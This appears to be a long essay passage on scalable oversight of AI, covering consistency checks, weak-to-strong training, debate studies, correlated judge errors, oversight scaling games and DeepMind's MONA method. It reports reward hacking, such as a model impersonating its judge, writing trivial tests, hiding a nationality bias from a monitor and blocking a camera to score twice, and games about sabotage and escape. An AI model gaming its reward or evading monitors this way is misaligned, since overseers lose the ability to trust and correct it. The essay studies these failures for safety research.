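| Forecasts obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row isn't comparable with the others. Its violation is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 gives a violation of 0.2.

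To test GPT-3.5 on bail decisions, the researchers took the records of 1,560 suspects and made versions that were clearly better or worse. GPT-3.5 refused bail to 78 of the suspects (5%) but would have granted it if their records had been worse.

A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measures incoherence by treating a system's probabilities as prices in a simulated betting market and calculating the profit a bettor could guarantee whatever happens. A check fails if the guaranteed profit is at least $0.01 on a market with a $1 subsidy. By my calculation, a forecaster who gives 55% to an event and 55% to its opposite just fails. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, so 1% for an event and 95% for its opposite fails clearly.

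Passing such checks proves little about whether a system is right. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the tests of opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule perfectly without knowing anything about the questions. A system that refuses bail to everyone never favors a defendant with a worse record. More capable systems can also pass if their errors are systematic. Rotating the board would not expose KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups, because it would misjudge the rotated ring as well.

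Developers can also train a system to pass consistency checks. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on rewording and Bayes' rule did not fall. Passing the tests a system was trained on is therefore weak evidence that it is coherent elsewhere. A failed check is much more informative, because it reveals a mistake even when nobody could have judged either answer alone.

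### Training a strong model on weak labels

Another approach is to train a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgments and hope that it becomes better than its teacher. The expert from the first section follows a rule that is right in 90% of cases, but random slips reduce the expert's accuracy to 82%. A student trained on thousands of this expert's labels can't predict the slips, so it fits the labels best by following the rule, and can score 90%. The same averaging let chess models outplay the people they copied.

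The cases where the rule itself is wrong are different because they follow a pattern, which a capable student can learn as easily as the rest of the rule. To score above 90%, the student has to disagree with its labels in exactly those cases, and it can do this only if it already knew something that pointed to the right answer.

A student model sometimes outperforms the weaker model that taught it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the 2023 experiment that made this idea well known, in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from the labels of a GPT-2-level model. The student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The usual explanations are that the student can represent the task better, that its training penalises complicated patterns, or that training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. *From Linear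 to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a related theory, in which the gain appears when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) puts the relationship in a formula:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is how far the student's answers depart from the teacher's labels, and ε is a correction. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.08 and the correction 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.14. Here the student improves on its teacher by disagreeing with it. But the student can also disagree because it is wrong, in which case ε is large. People who don't have the right answers can't tell from the disagreement which has happened.

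Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured the effect in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student closed a little under half of the gap between its supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. Some of this gain came from knowledge the student already had. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the correctly trained student got right, the supervisor's student was right 71.9% of the time. It also learned from the supervisor, since it was right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the correctly trained student got wrong. Students gained less on tasks where their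 errors were more similar to the supervisor's, but this correlation became much weaker, going from −0.85 to −0.35, when Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy.

Recent theory is less encouraging about systematic errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on biased labels doesn't lead to the right answer even with unlimited data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors that rely on misleading patterns, like the hospital markers in X-rays. It proposes retraining the student on the cases where the student is most confident. This may help if those confident answers are less biased than the supervisor's labels, but a model can be confident about an error it always makes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses that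 much depends on whether the strong model already knows the answer.

The problem with people supervising a machine that has an insight is their systematic errors. If radiologists label every cancer they cannot see as normal, the machine learns to call those cancers normal too. More careful labelling would make the labels more consistent but would not correct this error. The knee study avoided the problem by training on patients' reports of pain, which is possible only where there is a measure that doesn't depend on the experts' judgement.

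### How a debate can settle what the judge can't

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. In a simpler version, one system answers and another criticises the answer. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

Suppose an AI system claims that a company's 1,024 invoices add up to $1 million, and a second system disagrees. The judge has no time to add them up, so the second system asks the first for the total of each half. If the two totals don't add up to $1 million, the judge sees the error at once. If they do but the original claim is false, at least one of the totals must be wrong, and the second system picks that half and asks again. After ten rounds, a single invoice is left, and the judge can look at it. If the original claim is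 true and the first system answers honestly, the search finds no error.

The judge has now reached a verdict on the sum without working it out. So debate can let people judge claims they couldn't judge alone, by reducing a large claim to a small one.

Many disputes can't be narrowed down like this. If two systems argue over a mammogram on which radiologists see nothing, neither can point to a spot that a radiologist would recognise as cancer, so the argument ends with opposing claims about whether the tissue looks dangerous.

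A dispute can also fail when one side has good reason to think a conclusion is false, but nobody finds which of the thousands of steps leading to it is wrong. Theorists call an argument like this an obfuscated argument, and have designed forms of debate to reduce the problem. Finally, the judge may believe the more persuasive side.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose which of two statements was true, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. About half of them started with a false belief about the wider topic.

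Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. When a single AI system argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. But the judges who saw a debate started below the 50% that guessing would score. Afterward, 53 of the 92 were correct, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but it didn't make them reliable judges.

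Adding more judges helped. When groups voted after reading the debate, with more weight given to confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. Individual judgments made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. Voting and selecting by confidence make people's verdicts more consistent or pick out the better ones, while any new knowledge came from the debaters.

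Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway the judge. They had language models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or a well-placed first impression. In a study with 369 people, these changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a clear effect alone. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But nobody had trained the debaters to win, and training might make their rhetoric more persuasive.

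Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Overall, the judges were barely better than guessing. Those who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the idea that debate works when it leads people to something they can check, though the people who noticed the evidence may have been better judges anyway.

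### When a critic helps an AI judge

A weaker AI model can stand in for the human judge, which makes experiments cheaper and matches how developers might train future systems. The results are mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming or logic problems. A critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with letting the strong model defend its solution unopposed. They scored judges on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

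The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by 14 to 16 points, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. It made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B tested the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them.

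Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. But the pattern resembles automation bias in human reviewers. A critic's objection is useful for showing a judge where to look, but a judge who merely accepts it is still relying on an unchecked opinion.

The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed hardly any verdicts. A single critique may therefore be enough for checking individual answers. The systems may not need to argue at all. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two systems worked through their disagreements together instead. This beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did about 3% worse with stronger ones, apparently because the conflict gave them useful information.

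### Training with a critic

Training puts a judge under much more pressure than a single debate does, because the model learns whatever earns a high score. If the judge has a weakness, the model may learn to exploit it instead of learning the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

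Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training. With a critic that earned points whenever the judge rejected an answer, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%. The critic improved peak accuracy only slightly, but it also prevented the later decline, which matters more because nobody would know when to stop training without the correct answers.

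The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials they won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers imposed a word limit. When the researchers used a weaker judge, critics invented quotations and put false accusations in capital letters. A second round, in which the first model could reply, made up for much of the judge's weakness, though that model also used capitals and accusations.

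In a further test, the researchers found that a critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A system may therefore be able to detect a wrong answer and still be unable to show a weaker judge that it is wrong. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because the judge could solve about two thirds of these problems itself.

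### Judges with the same blind spots

An AI judge is a useful check only if it notices errors that the other system misses. Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In its simplest form, their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so we expect them to agree on 82%. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version of this measure also uses the models' probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

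Across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The judges' preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

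*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. The judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared these choices with reference labels. The results below are for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
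| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, yet together they provided little more independent evidence than one judge. Their errors had almost nothing in common with those of the small models, so adding the small models made the panel more diverse. But the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone, because most of the added judges were much worse.

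Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. Suppose three judges each disagree with the labels 8% of the time, and in half of those cases the label is wrong and all three judges are right. Even if their real mistakes were independent, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing some labels hardly affected their results, but they tested this on the small models, which disagreed with the labels so often that a few more wrong labels made little difference. When several strong models agree against a human label, we can't tell from their agreement whether they share a blind spot or have all noticed something that people missed.

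Other studies find that AI judges make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between language models and a different kind of judge built for making decisions. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

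Discussion among judges can make this worse. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with some copies holding the right answer and others the wrong one. Judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in a correct minority switched 11.1% of the time and those in an incorrect minority 27.8%.

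### How quickly does oversight weaken?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability between the overseen system and its overseer grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They then related each model's success in the games to its general ability, measured by its chess-style Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

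The estimates below are for an overseer rated 400 points lower than the system it oversees. With that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers have to identify a hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge has to pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer has to notice deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
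| Wargames | A monitor has to stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% means it provides hardly any oversight, because a judge who guesses is right half of the time. This is also the only reason debate looks much better than the others.

These figures are for an overseer who already gets help. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and so on up to the system in question. Every step has to work, so three independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed 73% of the time. Each step is more likely to succeed if it is smaller, but the chain then needs more steps. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success, which was one or two in Backdoor Code.

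The games also differed in who benefited from greater ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped saboteurs more than reviewers, because stronger models more often wrote sabotage that worked, although they hid it no better.

The percentages deserve little weight. The models were only following instructions to deceive in simplified games, and talking about an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The researchers tested only single steps, then used fitted lines to calculate how chains would perform, assuming that the steps are independent. If successive models share blind spots, the chance that all the steps succeed could be higher than calculated, since a chain that passes the first step would probably pass the rest. But adding steps would not catch a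 flaw that all the models miss.

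## What is lost if AI may act only on ideas that people understand?

AI would lose strategies like AlphaGo's move 37, whose value people can't see in advance. It would keep the ability to work quickly and steadily at the level of good experts. That ability may bring most of the benefit, and it is dangerous even by itself. Nobody knows how much the lost strategies would be worth outside games, and developers who give them up could fall behind competitors who don't.

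The clearest proposal for such a restriction is Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. This training method gives a machine no incentive to learn strategies that people wouldn't expect to work. Debate and critique, by contrast, are meant to help people judge whatever strategies a machine learns.

### How MONA works

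In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward, including rewards that come much later. At step i of a task with T steps, it maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

With MONA, it maximises only

immediate reward + approval

The immediate reward is what the action earns at once. The approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help later.

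Suppose a system that runs a shop can either advertise or make an odd change to its supplier contracts. Advertising earns 1 point now and 4 later, while the odd change earns nothing now and 10 later. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the totals, 5 and 10, so the system learns to change the contracts, even if nobody can tell why this works. An overseer who expects advertising to bring 4 points later, and sees no use in the odd change, gives approvals of 4 and 0. MONA adds these to the immediate points, for totals of 5 and 0, so the system learns to advertise. If it tries the odd change anyway, it still earns the 10 points later, but they don't make it more likely to repeat the change.

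The odd change could be a brilliant idea or the first step in falsifying the sales figures that determine the reward. MONA removes the incentive for both, so the overseer doesn't need to know which it is. This is the method's main strength and also its main drawback, because the AI has no incentive to pursue the brilliant idea.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using diagrams of cause and effect. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The system can still gain by making an action look better than it is, but not by setting up a trick for later.

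A system trained with MONA can carry out long plans, because the overseer can approve the first step of a plan that they understand. It can also outperform the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step accurately measures how well an expert would do by taking over afterwards, the system will do at least as well as the expert, since it always takes the best step by this measure and the expert sometimes doesn't. MONA can therefore keep the gains from consistency and some of those from deeper search.

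Move 37, by contrast, would have won little approval from professionals at the time, and the paper says that MONA would find such a move "difficult, if not impossible". But approval can change as people learn, and professionals who have trained with Go programs might well approve a similar move today. Overseers can also take time during training to listen to the system's reasons or commission a research project before deciding. MONA rules out only ideas that people can't recognise as good before they see the results.

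### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same easy test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. The MONA model earned less reward during training but did better on tests that the researchers had kept back. (The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers, so that they would have something left to learn, and this may have affected what they tried.)

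In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3).

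The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher because it had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones and then base its decisions on that tone. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. A program should push one box into a hole, and a camera then ends the game. If the program first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from DeepMind's released results and adds an experiment with a less reliable overseer.

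| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect overseer's approvals came from a program that already had the best intended plan. Heath replaced that program with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The result is weak evidence of how well such overseers would work, because Heath trained the program being overseen for only 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment. A program trained so briefly has hardly learned to do the task, so it has probably not learned to cheat at it either.

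All three tasks are small, and the researchers designed them to provoke cheating. They also tried a fourth, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't produce the stable collusion the researchers expected, so the comparison with MONA was inconclusive.

### What MONA can't prevent

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for people to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system.

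The approval also mustn't depend on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a separate, fixed model make the decision from the summary. When they used that model's success as the approval, the trick with the tone reappeared. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who noticed the trick would bet on the high reward it brings. Better predictions let overseers approve more good ideas, but can lead them to approve tricks they don't understand.

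Developers can compromise by letting a system learn from rewards a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, this helped when the overseer's approvals were inaccurate, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. MONA offers no guarantee, since a model may have picked up bad habits elsewhere or may stumble on a multi-step trick. Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for systems that people can't monitor and correct. They don't recommend it for current systems, which they think people can still monitor and correct.

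The restriction need not exclude every insight. A step can be large if people can check its result, as they can with a machine-checked proof. A developer could treat the whole search for a proof as one step and reward the system if Lean, a proof checker, accepts the result. The system could then use ideas that no mathematician understands, provided it couldn't affect anything else during the search. The main loss would be strategies that work only through a long series of events in the world, such as an unusual plan for running a company.

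### How much is long-range brilliance worth?

Perhaps little is lost, according to Barak and Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans reach further into the future. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules of thumb for days or weeks, but further ahead they do hardly better than a forecast of the usual weather for the season. Companies and countries are also hard to predict, partly because many people react to each other. Chess, by contrast, rewards long calculation because the rules never change and nothing outside the board can interfere.

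Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers can follow the reasoning and then track the market share. An AI chief executive might instead pursue a strategy that nobody can explain briefly and that pays off only if the company follows it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that the second approach would bring much extra benefit. They say an AI chief executive should be compared with people who have AI engineers and advisers, since nobody would have to compete with it unaided.

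As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on an army test of cognitive ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and members of parliament 0.7. If long-range decisions depended mostly on this kind of intelligence, we might expect the executives and politicians to score highest. But people get these jobs for many other reasons, and executives of large companies scored higher than those of small ones, who were only 0.4 above average. Differences among people also can't show what a system far outside the human range could do.

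One reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Another pointed out that science also depends on long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, and it wasn't obvious in the meantime that the outline would be useful.

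People who expect superior strategy to be decisive can also reply that a strategist doesn't need to foresee the distant future. A chess engine can't calculate to the end of most games, but it wins by evaluating each position a little better than its opponent, and these small advantages add up. If two companies start at the same size and better decisions make one grow 1% more than the other each month, it will be about 3.3 times as large as its rival after ten years. A better strategist can also keep more options open and react faster when events take an unexpected turn.

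Barak and Edelman could answer that good AI advisers would also improve the rival's monthly decisions. The disagreement is then about how much of the advantage remains once people have such advisers, which nobody has measured.

Barak and Edelman wrote their essay in the time of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. But a computer can check the answers in these fields, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to be strongest at work that people can evaluate on its own merits. The progress therefore doesn't settle the question about strategy.

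### How far steadiness alone can go

Greater reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose that a task succeeds only if every step succeeds, and that errors are independent. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 100-step task succeeds | 1,000-step task succeeds | Length at which half of tasks succeed |
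|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Each tenfold reduction in errors lets a system complete tasks ten times as long, without any new knowledge. Repairing errors works as well as avoiding them, so a system that makes an error in 1% of steps but detects and repairs nine out of ten does as well as one that makes an error in 0.1%.

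### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's original measurements, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

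If we count each minute of human work as one step, a horizon of one hour means about one fatal error in 87 steps, and a horizon of 12 hours means about one in 1,000. In principle, a lower error rate alone could therefore explain such an increase.

In practice, the results don't fit a constant error rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, an older model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant error rate, the 80% figure would be about 44 minutes. GPT-5 seems to have failed some fairly short tasks because they were hard for it, so improving on them may have required better knowledge as well as fewer slips.

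A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean people can hand over a day's work without checking it. With a constant error rate, a model with that horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes, and the pattern for GPT-5 suggests the true figure could be lower. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

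The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. For Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

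Equal ratios of time don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Expert work without new ideas

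AI systems do worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

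Yet AI already seems to speed up research a great deal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that capabilities have been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. The public can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

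Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the result as evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments would not have prevented such a speed-up, though it could still limit progress later. AI can speed up research before it has good judgement about what to study, because people can choose the directions and leave much of the work to AI.

Expert work without new ideas could also do serious harm. A system that works at one expert's pace all 168 hours of the week does the work of about 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks, so 1,000 copies do the work of about 4,200 experts. They could look for treatments or improve software, but they could also search for weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power companies, using only methods that security experts already know. Understanding every step would help people stop such an attack only if somebody were watching and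 wanted to stop it.

### Would cautious developers fall behind?

If opaque strategies bring an advantage, developers who refuse to use them may lose to those who don't. Barak and Edelman describe a similar condition for AI to escape human control. They say systems with long-term goals would have to be so much more useful in several key areas that any company or country without them would be at a severe disadvantage, and they doubt this will happen.

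How much the competition matters depends on the size of the advantage. If accepting opaque strategies makes a developer's progress 10% faster, the developer gains a lead of about five weeks in a year. If it doubles the speed, the lead is a year. A cautious developer might accept falling five weeks behind but would find it hard to accept falling a year behind.

Some of the advantage may not be real. In DeepMind's programming task, the ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA model but wrote worse programs. A developer who accepts strategies that nobody understands will also get some that only appear to work. This is a good reason to be careful, but careful developers may still face pressure from competitors, since customers and investors may see only the higher scores until something fails.

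Cautious developers could also catch up. Once a competitor's opaque strategy has visibly succeeded, people can study it, as Go players studied AlphaGo's moves, and overseers can then approve it. Developers can't catch up this way if the competitor keeps the strategy secret or if its first success is decisive.

Another way to limit the loss is to use MONA only where people can't check the results reliably and hidden failures would be serious. Ordinary reinforcement learning could continue in games and mathematics. But tasks whose results are hard to check, such as running a company, may also be the ones where competitors gain most from opaque strategies.

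A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage, but someone would have to inspect how each one trains its models. Developers have commercial reasons to keep this secret. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR's researchers still saw the confidential evidence and could publish their main conclusions, so outside inspection is possible without making training methods public. Competitors couldn't examine the evidence themselves, so they would have to trust the inspectors.
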